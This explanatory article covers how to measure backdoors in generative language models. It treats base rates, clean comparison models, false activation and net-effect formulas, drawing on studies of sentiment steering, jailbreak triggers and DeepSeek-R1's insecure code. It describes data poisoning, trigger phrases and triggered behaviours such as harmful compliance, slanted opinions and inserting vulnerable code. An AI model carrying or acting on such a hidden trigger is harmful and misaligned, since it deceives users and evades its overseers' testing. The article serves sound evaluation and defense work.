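# Base rates and false activation in measuring backdoors in generative language models

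## Why a success rate alone says little about an open-ended backdoor

A language model is a program trained on very large collections of examples to write text in reply to text. A backdoor is a behaviour, called the payload, that an attacker has trained into the model and that should appear only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a topic or some other condition the attacker has chosen. Without it, the model should behave as its users expect, so ordinary testing gives its owner little reason to suspect a backdoor.

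Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example. A model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, the model answers Lima. If the same question begins with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees that the answer is Quito. Agreeing with the user's mistake is the payload. Other triggers are harder to spot. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, used a topic as the trigger, so that the model slanted whatever it wrote about Joe Biden and treated other subjects normally. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions attacks triggered by short strings scattered across a conversation, and one triggered by fine-tuning the model, which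 means training it further.

Attackers usually install a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples in which the trigger and the payload occur together. The model learns this pairing like any other pattern in the data, and the remaining examples keep its behaviour normal when the trigger is absent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that just 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of both 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text.

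The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, or ASR. The evaluator puts the trigger into a set of test prompts, runs the backdoored model on them and counts the replies that contain the payload:

ASR = (triggered prompts on which the backdoored model produces the payload ÷ all triggered prompts) × 100%

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the formula in this form. For a jailbreaking backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests, it counts any reply other than a refusal as a success. Khilar computes the rate over 96 triggered prompts and takes a value near 100% as the sign of a working backdoor. That inference is safe in this experiment because the same models answer about 88% of the untriggered prompts correctly, so they can repeat the user's mistake on at most about 12%. It may not be safe in other experiments, depending on how often a model that nobody attacked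 would produce the payload anyway.

### What an unattacked model does by chance

To interpret a backdoor's success rate, an evaluator needs the base rate, which is how often a clean model produces the payload on the same prompts. A clean model is a comparison model that was not trained on the poisoned examples. The expected base rate depends on the kind of payload.

If the payload is a fixed and unusual string, the base rate is practically zero. Yan and colleagues poisoned a model so that it would insert the line `print("pwned!")` into Python code. On 164 programming problems, the clean model never wrote the line and the backdoored model wrote it in 39.6% of its answers, so the whole 39.6% is due to the attack. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used complete sentences as payloads, including a claim that the moon is made of green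 cheese. They tested four models that fill in many words of a reply at once. Success rates averaged 96% to 99% depending on the model, and the rate was 0% on the same prompts without the trigger. For payloads like these, reporting only the ASR leaves out very little information.

Class labels are different because they turn up without any attack. Much of the earlier research on backdoors in text dealt with classifiers, which sort texts into k categories, and there the payload is a label: the model calls a film review positive whatever the review says. If a test set holds equally many items of each class, an accurate classifier correctly gives the target label to one item in k, and a model that guesses blindly gives it about as often. *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attack that hides an instruction in the template that formats a conversation and involves no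 training, therefore sets the baseline at 50% for two classes, 25% for four and 7.14% for fourteen. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, reports roughly the expected rate for four clean models on a two-way sentiment task, between 51% and 59%.

One in k is only a rule of thumb, because the base rate depends on how the evaluator builds the test set. *BITE* (2022) counts only items whose true label differs from the target, so a clean model scores a "success" only when it mislabels an item as the target. That should keep the base rate to a few per cent, unless the trigger itself causes errors. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) examines attacks whose trigger is a style, with the input rewritten, for example, as poetry or in the manner of Shakespeare or the Bible. Clean classifiers gave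 the target label to between 79% and 91% of the rewritten inputs. In hate-speech detection with poetry as the trigger, poisoning raised the rate only from 88.55% to 90.04%. With a rare word as the trigger, the clean rate was about 9% and the backdoored rate 100%. The clean rates for style triggers are high partly because rewriting produces text unlike the classifier's training data, and partly because it sometimes changes the meaning so much that the target label becomes correct. Some later evaluations train clean models for comparison, as *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) does for every configuration in its collection of roughly 800 backdoored models.

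For open-ended payloads there is no rule of thumb. A payload is open-ended when many different outputs count as success, as with a hostile tone, harmful advice or insecure code, and ordinary models produce all of these some of the time. The sentiment experiments by Yan and colleagues, which used 200 test questions per topic, give an idea of the spread:

| Slant the attacker wants | Clean model | Backdoored model |
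|---|---|---|
| Positive about Joe Biden | 82.5% | 93.0% |
| Positive about abortion | 35.5% | 73.0% |
| Negative about Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% |

The positive Biden attack had the highest success rate but changed the fewest answers, about 21 in 200, compared with 89 in 200 for the negative attack on the same topic. Even within a single study, with one victim model and one judge of sentiment, base rates ranged from 0% to 82.5%, and nobody could have known them without running the clean model.

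A loose criterion for success also raises the base rate. A program can search for a fixed string, but a person or model has to decide whether a reply shows an open-ended payload. If every reply except a refusal counts as jailbroken, a muddled or evasive answer counts as a success for the clean model as well as the backdoored one. Hughes and colleagues therefore use one fixed judge for each payload and apply it identically to triggered and untriggered replies.

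### The four-cell table

An evaluator can vary the model and the presence of the trigger, which gives four measurements. In the notation below, the letter stands for the model (C for clean, B for backdoored) and the digit for the trigger (1 if present, 0 if absent). Each measurement is the percentage of prompts on which the payload appears.

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
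| **Clean model** | C0: base rate on untriggered prompts | C1: base rate on triggered prompts |
| **Backdoored model** | B0: trigger-free rate | B1: attack success rate |

B1 is the figure that authors usually report. It measures how often the payload appears when the attacker uses the trigger.

C1 is how often the payload would have appeared on the same triggered prompts if nobody had poisoned the model. "Base rate" on its own means C1. Running a clean model on triggered prompts is useful, even though the trigger has no special meaning for that model, because a trigger can produce the payload without poisoning. This accounted for most of the effect with the rewritten inputs that Shen and colleagues examined.

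B0 measures how often people who know nothing about the trigger will run into the payload, and C0 measures how often they would run into it with the clean model. Interpreting B0 requires C0, because a B0 of 20% is alarming if C0 is 1% but unremarkable if C0 is 19%. A backdoor shows false activation when the payload appears without the full trigger more often than the clean model produces it on the same inputs.

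A fifth measurement, the near-trigger rate Bn, is how often the backdoored model produces the payload on inputs that resemble the trigger or contain part of it. For example, one trigger in *ToxScreen* is a phrase stating that the year is 2027, and the same phrase with 2026 is a near-trigger input. Souly and colleagues report the complement, near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of these inputs on which the model does not produce the payload.

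### Two attacks that both report 90%

Suppose two attackers each want a customer-service model to insult its users, and each trains in a backdoor with the same trigger phrase. The numbers in this example are invented, and each is based on 100 prompts.

| | C0 | C1 | B0 | B1 | Bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 4% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 7% |
| Attack B | 4% | 5% | 88% | 90% | 89% |

Both attackers can truthfully report a success rate of 90%. The base rate does not distinguish the attacks either, since a clean model insults 5% of the customers in both cases, but B0 does. Attack A produced a backdoor, and the trigger switches the insults on. Attack B produced a model that is about as rude without the trigger as with it, which the company would notice within an hour of ordinary testing.

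Attack B is a hidden failure of stealth, and the evaluator misses it by leaving out B0. A different mistake, overstated effectiveness, comes from leaving out C1. Here the attacker gets credit for behaviour that the model showed before anyone touched it. Real figures from Li and colleagues illustrate it, for a jailbreaking backdoor with a single-word trigger in two models:

| | C0 | C1 | B0 | B1 |
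|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 10.53% | 15.79% | 9.09% | 90.91% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.47% | 83.21% | 57.92% | 89.80% |

The success rates on the two models differ by about one point. The attack turned LLaMA from a model that mostly refused harmful requests into one that mostly complied, whereas Mistral already complied with 83% of them, so an attacker hardly needed a backdoor. The trigger still has some effect on Mistral, because the backdoored model complies with only 58% of requests without it. Training on the poisoned data seems to have made Mistral more cautious in general, and the trigger reversed that and raised compliance slightly above its original level. The attack therefore added either 7 points or 32, depending on whether the evaluator compares B1 with C1 or with B0. Both models are several generations old, and their percentages will not carry over to current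 ones. The clean LLaMA figures equal 2/19 and 3/19, which suggests a very small test set, so the trigger's apparent effect on that clean model may come from a single prompt.

Clean accuracy, which many evaluators report beside the success rate to cover stealth, can mean two different things, so readers have to check which one a paper reports. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* it is the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. The model from Attack B could score well on this measure, since an insulting reply can still give the right opening hours. Souly and colleagues use the term for the share of untriggered outputs that don't contain their payload, a switch from English to German. That share is 100% minus B0, which is the number an evaluator needs.

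If a backdoor often activates without its trigger, defenders also have trouble finding the trigger by testing. Hughes and colleagues searched for planted triggers by inserting about 24,000 candidate strings, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranking the strings by success rate. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. In a model like the one from Attack B, nearly every string would score around 90%, so the real trigger would not stand out.

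Even an evaluator who measures B0 can misread it without C0. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested a safety-bypass backdoor in the diffusion model LLaDA-8B and found harmful compliance on 89% of prompts with the trigger and 18% without it. They attribute the 18% to the model's own willingness to answer harmful prompts rather than to the backdoor. That is plausible, but their table gives no clean-model rate for comparison, and a backdoor that sometimes activates without its trigger could produce the same number. Running the unpoisoned LLaDA on the same 100 prompts would distinguish the two explanations.

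## Choosing the clean model and measuring its base rate

The LLaDA case requires the evaluator to run "the unpoisoned model", but several models fit that description. An attacker normally fine-tunes an existing model on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned examples. The evaluator can use the model from before the fine-tuning, repeat the fine-tuning without the poisoned examples, or repeat it with harmless examples in their place. These clean models can have different base rates.

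### Three possible clean models

The original model is the easiest choice because it needs no training. Comparing against it rules out the possibility that the behaviour was there from the start. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) used it as their clean model in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to write positively or negatively about Joe Biden, abortion or OpenAI, and had another model score the negativity of each reply from 0 to 1. The original model averaged 0.13 on all three topics, which left a positive backdoor very little room to lower the score. The most positive backdoor reached 0.10, whereas the strongest negative one reached 0.61. These are average scores, not the share of replies that show the payload, so they don't fit into the four-cell table.

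Comparing an attacked model with the original cannot show whether fine-tuning of any kind would have changed the behaviour. One attack that should have made the model more positive about Biden instead raised its negativity to 0.22. Das and colleagues suspect the training method was the cause. It learns from the contrast between a preferred and a rejected reply, and the original replies were already fairly positive, so there was little contrast. The original model never went through that training, so comparing against it cannot test this explanation.

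A matched clean fine-tune can separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of the other training data. The evaluator trains the original model with the same settings on the same data, minus the poisoned examples. In the collection by Hughes and colleagues, the training data for a jailbreaking backdoor has three parts: harmful requests that contain the trigger, with replies that comply; harmful requests without the trigger, with refusals; and ordinary instructions with ordinary replies. The clean model trains on the last two parts, so it gets the same additional refusal training as the backdoored model. An evaluator who used the original model as the baseline could mistake a general increase in caution for a property of the backdoor, or miss part of the trigger's effect because the added caution cancels it out.

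There is also evidence that much of fine-tuning's effect on a model has little to do with the content of the examples. Khilar used only a model's weights to measure how strongly fine-tuning had changed its response to each token in its vocabulary. The token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model correlated at 0.78. This result concerns weights, not behaviour, but it is a good reason not to attribute every difference between a backdoored model and its original to the poison.

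If the trigger is a topic, the backdoored model differs from a matched clean fine-tune not only in the payload but also in having trained on many more examples about that topic. This extra exposure might change how the model writes about the topic even if every added example were harmless. The evaluator can test this by training a model with the poisoned examples replaced by harmless ones on the same topic, ideally the same prompts with ordinary replies. The sentiment experiments in the previous section included such a model, and its rates stayed within five points of the original model's.

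The idea also works for payloads other than sentiment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn to write insecure code and then also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. One control model, trained on the same coding requests but with secure code as the replies, gave almost no harmful answers, which rules out the requests themselves as the cause.

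| Clean model | Explanation it rules out | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | The model already behaved this way | Whether fine-tuning alone changed the behaviour |
| Fine-tuned on the same data without the poison | Ordinary fine-tuning changed the behaviour | Whether harmless examples about the topic would have had the same effect |
| Fine-tuned with harmless examples about the trigger's topic | More training on the topic changed the behaviour | How the model would behave if nobody had added examples about the topic |

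An evaluator who can use only one of these models should choose the one fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. The base rate is meant to estimate how often the payload would have appeared without an attack. In that case, the developer would still have fine-tuned the model on the ordinary data but would not have added the extra examples about the topic. One clean model is enough for several attacks if they share the same ordinary data and training settings. The harmless-topic model is worth adding when the trigger is a topic.

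The recommended model does not exist when every training example is poisoned, because removing the poison leaves nothing to train on. This happens in some runs by Das and colleagues, who assume that the attacker controls the whole training process. The right comparison is then the original model, though the evaluator can still train a second model on the same prompts with the original model's own replies.

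Whichever clean model the evaluator chooses, the rest of the procedure has to be the same for it and the backdoored model. Khilar found that a difference in training recipe made 2 of 6 clean models look suspicious until a rescaling step corrected for it. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on identical data with different random seeds. After one system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), some of them claimed to be Hitler in 90% of replies and others in none. A gap between one clean and one backdoored model may therefore be partly luck, so it is sensible to train several models per condition where the budget allows. Dubiński and colleagues trained between three and ten in their main experiments. The same judge should score all the replies. For coding agents, the software around the model should also stay the same, because in *NameTrap* (2026) the rate of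 vulnerable code varied widely between agent frameworks.

### Why the clean model must see the trigger

A trigger can affect a clean model because it is text, and ordinary text influences models. Hughes and colleagues, in their summary of the same project, point out that any model will answer in Spanish if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". If an attacker chose this phrase as the trigger and Spanish replies as the payload, the ASR and C1, the base rate on triggered prompts, would both be close to 100%, and the attack would have achieved nothing. A trigger with no relevant meaning can also affect a clean model by making the input so unusual that the model handles it badly.

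Shen and colleagues were the first to make this case in detail, in a 2022 study of text classifiers. For each attack, they trained one classifier on clean data and another on partly poisoned data, then ran both on the same triggered test texts. The attacks used three kinds of trigger: a style such as poetry or Shakespeare, a particular sentence structure, and a rare inserted word. The table gives the percentage of triggered texts to which each classifier gave the attacker's label. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, AG News contains news items, and OLID contains posts that may be offensive. BERT and LSTM are two types of classifier.

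| Trigger | Test texts | Classifier | Trained on clean data | Trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style (four styles) | SST-2 | BERT and two variants | 79–85% | 90–98% |
| Style (four styles) | AG News | BERT and two variants | 80–87% | 94–98% |
| Sentence structure | SST-2 | LSTM | 47.59% | 93.08% |
| Sentence structure | SST-2 | BERT | 25.46% | 98.18% |
| Sentence structure | OLID | LSTM, BERT | 5.34%, 3.76% | 98.38%, 99.19% |
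| Sentence structure | AG News | LSTM, BERT | 4.82%, 6.02% | 98.49%, 94.09% |
| Rare word | SST-2 | BERT | 8.92% | 100% |

All of these attacks look about equally strong in the last column, but the clean classifiers show that most of the style attacks' success came from the rewriting. Shen and colleagues therefore proposed subtracting the clean rate from the ASR. The sentence-structure trigger had a base rate of 48% with one classifier on film reviews and about 5% on news, so a trigger's base rate on one task is a poor guide to its base rate on another.

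The previous section gave two causes for the high clean rates, unfamiliar text and changed meaning. Shen and colleagues measured only the first. Using a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, they classed 21.1% of the style-rewritten SST-2 texts as out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Changed meaning also occurs. One rewritten review reads "this is the lame horror, but it is lame", and a classifier that labels it negative is correct. They found such cases with a tool for detecting mislabelled examples, checked them by hand and published four, but did not report how common they are. Both causes are therefore real, but how much each contributes is uncertain. Even if every out-of-distribution text had received the attacker's label, that would explain only about a quarter of a 79% base rate.

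How far this applies to models that write free text depends on the payload. A classifier has to pick one of a few labels, so an input that confuses it has a good chance of getting the attacker's label. A generative model confused by odd wording is much less likely to start insulting its user. Dubiński and colleagues found that system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced harmful answers from models trained on insecure code under an instruction to be evil, but not from the original GPT-4.1 or the model fine-tuned on secure code.

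The results are different when the payload is a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to comply with a request or whether to call a piece of code safe. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), ordinary models judged whether code contained a vulnerability, using prompts that included wording irrelevant to the code. With neutral wording, LLaMA 4 missed about 9% of the vulnerable C and C++ samples. It missed 46% with one version of a positive framing and 18% with another. The framing made the model less likely to answer "vulnerable" without making it worse at telling good code from bad. With neutral wording it also called 91% of the safe samples vulnerable, and the positive framing reduced that figure to 57%. Suppose an attacker used this framing as the trigger for a backdoor that lets vulnerable code pass as safe. The clean model would already pass 46% of the triggered samples, but an evaluator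 who had measured only C0 would put the base rate at 9%.

Triggers that rewrite the whole prompt need the same care in generative models. One backdoor in the collection by Hughes and colleagues responds to harmful requests in Gen-Z slang, much like the 2022 style attacks. A clean model might fail to recognise a harmful request in slang, or the slang version might no longer ask for anything harmful. Either would make the clean model comply more often, and the only way to measure by how much is to run it on the slang versions.

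Testing with the trigger also guards against a bad choice of clean model. Dubiński and colleagues re-examined a control model from earlier work, which was trained on the same insecure code but with prompts that requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. This model had not given harmful answers to general questions in the earlier tests. Dubiński and colleagues put the same questions inside a short text about preparing class materials, similar to the training prompts, and GPT-4.1 models trained on this data gave harmful answers 7.1% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same text. An evaluator who used the teaching model as a baseline and tested it only on plain questions would have measured a base rate of nearly 0% and missed that the model had a trigger.

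The evaluator cannot tell from C1 why a trigger affects the clean model. One way to test this is to replace the trigger with something equally disruptive but meaningless. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) swaps a trigger word for the string "zxfv", a trigger sentence for "David loves soccer.", and a trigger rewrite for a fresh paraphrase by another model. If the clean model produces the payload equally often after the swap, the cause is the disturbance to the text. If the rate falls back to C0, the trigger's meaning is the more likely cause.

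### When there is no clean model

Evaluators often have no clean model for comparison. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an outside auditor examining a published model. The auditor cannot fine-tune a matched clean model because they have no access to the training data, and an attacker may have deleted the poisoned part of it anyway. If the publisher names the model they started from, the auditor can compare against that, but the publisher may be dishonest, and the original model may itself contain the backdoor.

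The next best comparison is with sibling models, meaning models of similar ability from other developers. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, worked out a procedure for this. They put the same questions to the suspect model and to a group of others, and a judging model scores each reply on a scale from factual to censored. For each question,

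deviation = suspect model's score − median score of the other models

The overall result is the median deviation across all questions, with a statistical test of whether it exceeds the deviation among the other models. As a check on the method, a Llama model was fine-tuned on data in which 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the replies came from DeepSeek's chatbot, and the deviation grew with that share.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum asked DeepSeek-R1 100 questions about subjects that are sensitive in China. The model deviated clearly when they used DeepSeek's own service but not when Amazon hosted it, and neither version deviated on 100 questions about sensitive subjects in US politics. Meta's chatbot showed a similar pattern on questions about Meta, while the openly available Llama 4 model behind it did not. The behaviour therefore came at least partly from what the companies added or changed in their deployments.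 An evaluator who finds a suspicious rate through a company's website should repeat the test on the downloadable model before concluding that anyone trained the behaviour into it.

Comparing a suspect model with its siblings can show that its behaviour is unusual, but not that poisoning caused it. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that most of their comparison models come from Western developers and that a different selection could change the result. They advise auditors to first test each comparison model as if it were the suspect, to find out whether any is an outlier. It also helps to know how the siblings were trained, because one that learned from the suspect's replies may have picked up the same behaviour.

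The evaluator can also keep the suspect model and replace the suspected trigger with neutral wording of the same form. For a jailbreaking backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, Hughes and colleagues measured a success rate of 97% with the planted trigger, but the median for thousands of unrelated strings was 53%. A 55% success rate for a suspicious string would therefore not be evidence that it is the trigger. Matched neutral prompts show whether particular wording has a special effect, but not whether that effect comes from poisoning or from the ordinary meaning of the words. For example, "Respond Spanish:" would look like a perfect trigger in such a test. If sibling models react the same way to the same prompts, ordinary meaning is the likelier explanation.

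CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) combined these approaches in a large test of DeepSeek-R1. The company wrote 50 coding tasks and varied the sentence of the system prompt that described who the code was for. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the sentence, and a judging model rated the security of the code. The company used the downloadable model, so filters in DeepSeek's own service could not affect the result. With no added description, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. The company describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline, and the absolute increase is about 8 percentage points.

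That comparison does not isolate the effect of mentioning Tibet, because the baseline prompt mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. A model might write different code for industrial equipment wherever it is. CrowdStrike also tested "for an industrial control system" without a place, which would be the right neutral prompt, but published no rate for it. Fifty tasks run five times make only 250 replies per version, so the gap is about 20 replies, and with 121 versions some gaps of that size could arise by chance. However, CrowdStrike reports statistically significant increases for several versions, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The judge agreed with a human rater on 91% of a sample of 85 replies. If its mistakes were equally common for all versions, they would tend to shrink the gap rather than create it.

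The comparison with other models is stronger in one respect, because it shows that the refusals depend on something about DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it, so mentioning Falun Gong doesn't by itself cause refusals in models generally.

Neither result establishes intent. The rates are evidence that certain words change this model's behaviour, but a planted backdoor is only one of several things that would produce such a pattern. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's values may have taught it to associate these groups with something bad, which affected its code as a side effect. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's replies often showed even stronger effects, so a model can acquire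 such a pattern from another model's output without anyone planting it. To tell a backdoor from a side effect, an investigator would need evidence about the training, such as the data or the instructions given to the people who prepared it.

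## Calculating how much of the behaviour the backdoor caused

A rise from 19% to 27.2%, as in CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1, can be reported as an absolute increase of 8 percentage points or a relative increase of almost 50%. An evaluator who has measured C1, the base rate on triggered prompts, and B1, the attack success rate, still has to choose how to compare them, and the choice can change which of two attacks looks stronger.

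### Three formulas for the net effect

difference = B1 − C1

ratio = B1 ÷ C1

share of room used = (B1 − C1) ÷ (100% − C1)

For CrowdStrike's rates, the difference is 8.2 points, the ratio is 1.43 and the share of room used is 10%.

The difference is the number of extra payloads per 100 prompts. It is easy to interpret, and it can be calculated even when the clean model never produces the payload. However, a high base rate limits how large it can get. If the clean model produces the payload on 82.5% of prompts, no attack can add more than 17.5 points, so a small difference may mean that the attack is weak or that the base rate left little room for an increase.

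The ratio of the backdoored rate to the clean rate shows how many times more often the payload appears in the backdoored model's replies. It is unstable when the base rate is low. If the payload appears in 40 of 200 backdoored replies and 1 of 200 clean ones, the ratio is 40, but one more clean payload would halve it. If the clean model never produces the payload, the ratio is undefined. At a high base rate the ratio can barely exceed 1. For a clean rate of 82.5%, its maximum is 1.21. Shen and colleagues regard the ASR as a significant overestimate of the attack if the clean rate is more than a quarter of the backdoored rate, a threshold that is a convention.

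The share of room used is the estimated fraction of prompts that the attack converted, out of those on which the clean model does not produce the payload. Biologists call the same calculation Abbott's formula. *Biocontrol of invasive pheretimoid earthworms using Beauveria bassiana*, for example, uses it to correct the death rate of worms exposed to a fungus for the deaths among untreated worms. The formula becomes unreliable when the base rate is close to 100%, because it then divides by a very small number. It also assumes that an attack could convert every remaining prompt, which is often false.

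Shen and colleagues call the difference the attack success rate difference, or ASRD, and define it with an absolute value:

ASRD = |B1 − C1|

Because ASRD is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether an attack raised or lowered the rate. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code on 40% of triggered prompts. An attack that raises the rate to 70% and one that lowers it to 10% both have an ASRD of 30 points, although the second made the model safer. The positive Biden attack by Das and colleagues, for example, had the opposite of its intended effect.

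The absolute value also turns random variation into an apparent effect. Two identical models that each produce the payload about half the time will differ by roughly 4 points on average in a test with 200 prompts. Averaging over repeated tests would cancel out the signed differences but not the absolute ones, so it is better to report B1 − C1 with its sign. It is also better to recalculate any ASRD quoted from Shen and colleagues from the raw rates, because their summary table repeats the figures for Bible style under all four styles. For poetry, with the classifier BERT on film reviews, the rates are 93.35% and 79.45%, a difference of 13.90 points, but the table gives 14.72.

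### Steering a model's opinions

The sentiment attacks by Yan and colleagues show how much the choice of formula matters. The researchers call their method virtual prompt injection, because the backdoored model behaves as if someone had added a hidden instruction to the user's question. They attacked Alpaca 7B, a model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions with replies by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

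To make the poisoned examples, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write questions about a topic. They gave each question to the teacher model with an instruction to make the sentiment towards the topic subtly more positive or more negative. They stored the question and the slanted reply without the instruction, so Alpaca had to learn the slant from the examples. The 520 poisoned examples replaced 1% of the training data.

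For each topic, ChatGPT rated the sentiment of the replies to 200 test questions from −5 to +5. Scores above zero counted as positive and scores below zero as negative. The clean model is Alpaca trained on the original data. The last three columns below are calculated from the published rates.

| Slant and topic | Clean model (C1) | Backdoored model (B1) | Difference | Ratio | Share of room used |
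|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, Biden | 82.5% | 93.0% | 10.5 points | 1.1 | 60% |
| Positive, OpenAI | 82.0% | 97.0% | 15.0 points | 1.2 | 83% |
| Positive, abortion | 35.5% | 73.0% | 37.5 points | 2.1 | 58% |
| Negative, Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | 44.5 points | none | 45% |
| Negative, OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 66.0 points | 12.0 | 70% |
| Negative, abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 22.0 points | 3.2 | 24% |

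Among the positive attacks, abortion has the lowest success rate and by far the largest difference. Across all six attacks, positive OpenAI and positive Biden have the two highest success rates and the two smallest differences.

The share of room used puts the positive attacks back in their original order of OpenAI, Biden and abortion, but the gap between the last two is too small to mean anything. The clean model left only 35 questions about Biden without a positive reply, and the attack's net gain was 21. A gain of 20 would have put Biden at 57%, below abortion. If the two models' replies vary independently, the variance formula given with Abbott's correction in the earthworm study yields a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of about 12 percentage points for Biden and 5 for abortion.

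The difference also depends on the choice of clean model. The Alpaca model that Yan and colleagues trained on harmless examples about each topic was positive about Biden in 78.0% of replies and about OpenAI in 86.5%. Against this model, the difference is 15.0 points for Biden and 10.5 for OpenAI, whereas the table has these two figures the other way round. A few points of variation between clean models can therefore reverse the ranking of these two attacks. The result for abortion is more robust, with a difference of 38.5 points.

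Subtracting the base rate also helps when comparing attack methods. With AutoPoison, which trains on slanted replies to unrelated questions, 88.0% of the model's replies about Biden were positive, close to the 93.0% with virtual prompt injection. Subtracting the clean model's rate of 82.5% shows that AutoPoison added 5.5 points and virtual prompt injection 10.5, nearly twice as much.

Comparisons between victim models need the same correction, using each model's own clean rate. Yan and colleagues repeated the negative attacks on models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. For abortion, the success rate less than doubled, from 16.0% in the smallest model to 28.0% in the largest. The clean rates were 12.5% and 15.5%, so the difference between the success rate and the clean rate more than tripled, from 3.5 to 12.5 points.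 The 3.5-point difference is only 7 replies in 200, so the exact growth is uncertain.

### What the formulas assume about each prompt

A difference of 37.5 points does not necessarily mean that the backdoor caused the payload on exactly 37.5% of prompts. Each prompt belongs to one of four groups:

| | Backdoored model produces the payload | Backdoored model does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean model produces the payload** | No change | Backdoor prevented it |
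| **Clean model does not** | Backdoor caused it | No change |

B1 counts the left column and C1 counts the top row. The prompts on which both models produce the payload cancel out in the subtraction, which leaves

B1 − C1 = share caused − share prevented

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what follows from this for causes and effects in general. If the cause never prevents the effect, and nothing else differs between the two conditions, each formula has an exact causal meaning:

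- The difference is the share of all prompts on which the backdoor caused the payload.
- The share of room used is the probability that the backdoor produces the payload on a prompt where the clean model does not.
- The ratio gives the share of the attack's successes that the backdoor caused, which is 1 − 1 ÷ ratio. For the positive attacks this is 11% for Biden, 15% for OpenAI and 51% for abortion.

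If the backdoor may have prevented some payloads, the rates give only a range for the share of prompts on which it caused the payload. The range runs from B1 − C1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of B1 and 100% − C1. For positive steering on abortion, the range is 37.5% to 64.5%. For negative steering on Biden, the share is exactly 44.5%, because the clean model produced no negative replies that the backdoor could have prevented.

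Medical researchers often have to settle for such a range, since a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. An evaluator, however, can give the same prompt to both models and count the prevented payloads directly. Either model may reply differently to the same prompt each time, so the evaluator should run each prompt several times before assigning it to a group.

Yan and colleagues published sample replies that show three of the groups. When asked what data OpenAI uses to train its models, the clean model gave a neutral answer and the negatively steered model gave a negative one, so the backdoor caused this payload. When asked whether OpenAI had been involved in anything controversial, both models' answers scored −3. When asked about the foreign policy challenges facing Biden, both models gave neutral answers.

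Some evaluators filter the prompts instead of subtracting a base rate. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts successes only among inputs that the backdoored model classified correctly before the trigger was added. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) does much the same for classifiers and also leaves out inputs that already had the attacker's label. It measures jailbreak success as 100% minus the refusal rate, which does not remove the base rate.

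Filtering resembles the share of room used, because it considers only prompts that did not already produce the payload. But it compares the backdoored model with itself, not with a clean model given the same triggered prompts. So if rewriting a review as poetry would confuse any classifier, the resulting errors still count as backdoor successes.

Filtering also works poorly when replies vary from run to run. Suppose a clean model answers each question about abortion positively 35.5% of the time. An evaluator runs it once, discards the questions that got positive answers and runs the rest again. About 35.5% of the remaining questions will get positive answers, so the base rate is unchanged. Real questions differ in how often they get positive answers, so filtering would remove some of the base rate, but not all of it.

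### How far the attack could have gone

The share of room used is calculated as if the payload rate could reach 100%, but some prompts leave little opportunity for the payload. Yan and colleagues give the example of asking under whom Biden served as vice president, which a model can hardly answer negatively without giving a bad answer. They found that negative steering stopped improving once 1% of the training data was poisoned, and they attribute this to such questions.

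They estimated a more realistic ceiling by giving the teacher model the slanting instruction openly along with each test question. The evaluator can then replace 100% in the formula with the teacher's rate:

share of the gap closed = (B1 − C1) ÷ (teacher's rate − C1)

| Slant and topic | Teacher with the instruction | Share of room used | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, Biden | 98.0% | 60% | 68% |
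| Positive, OpenAI | 97.5% | 83% | 97% |
| Positive, abortion | 83.5% | 58% | 78% |
| Negative, Biden | 44.0% | 45% | 101% |
| Negative, OpenAI | 76.5% | 70% | 94% |
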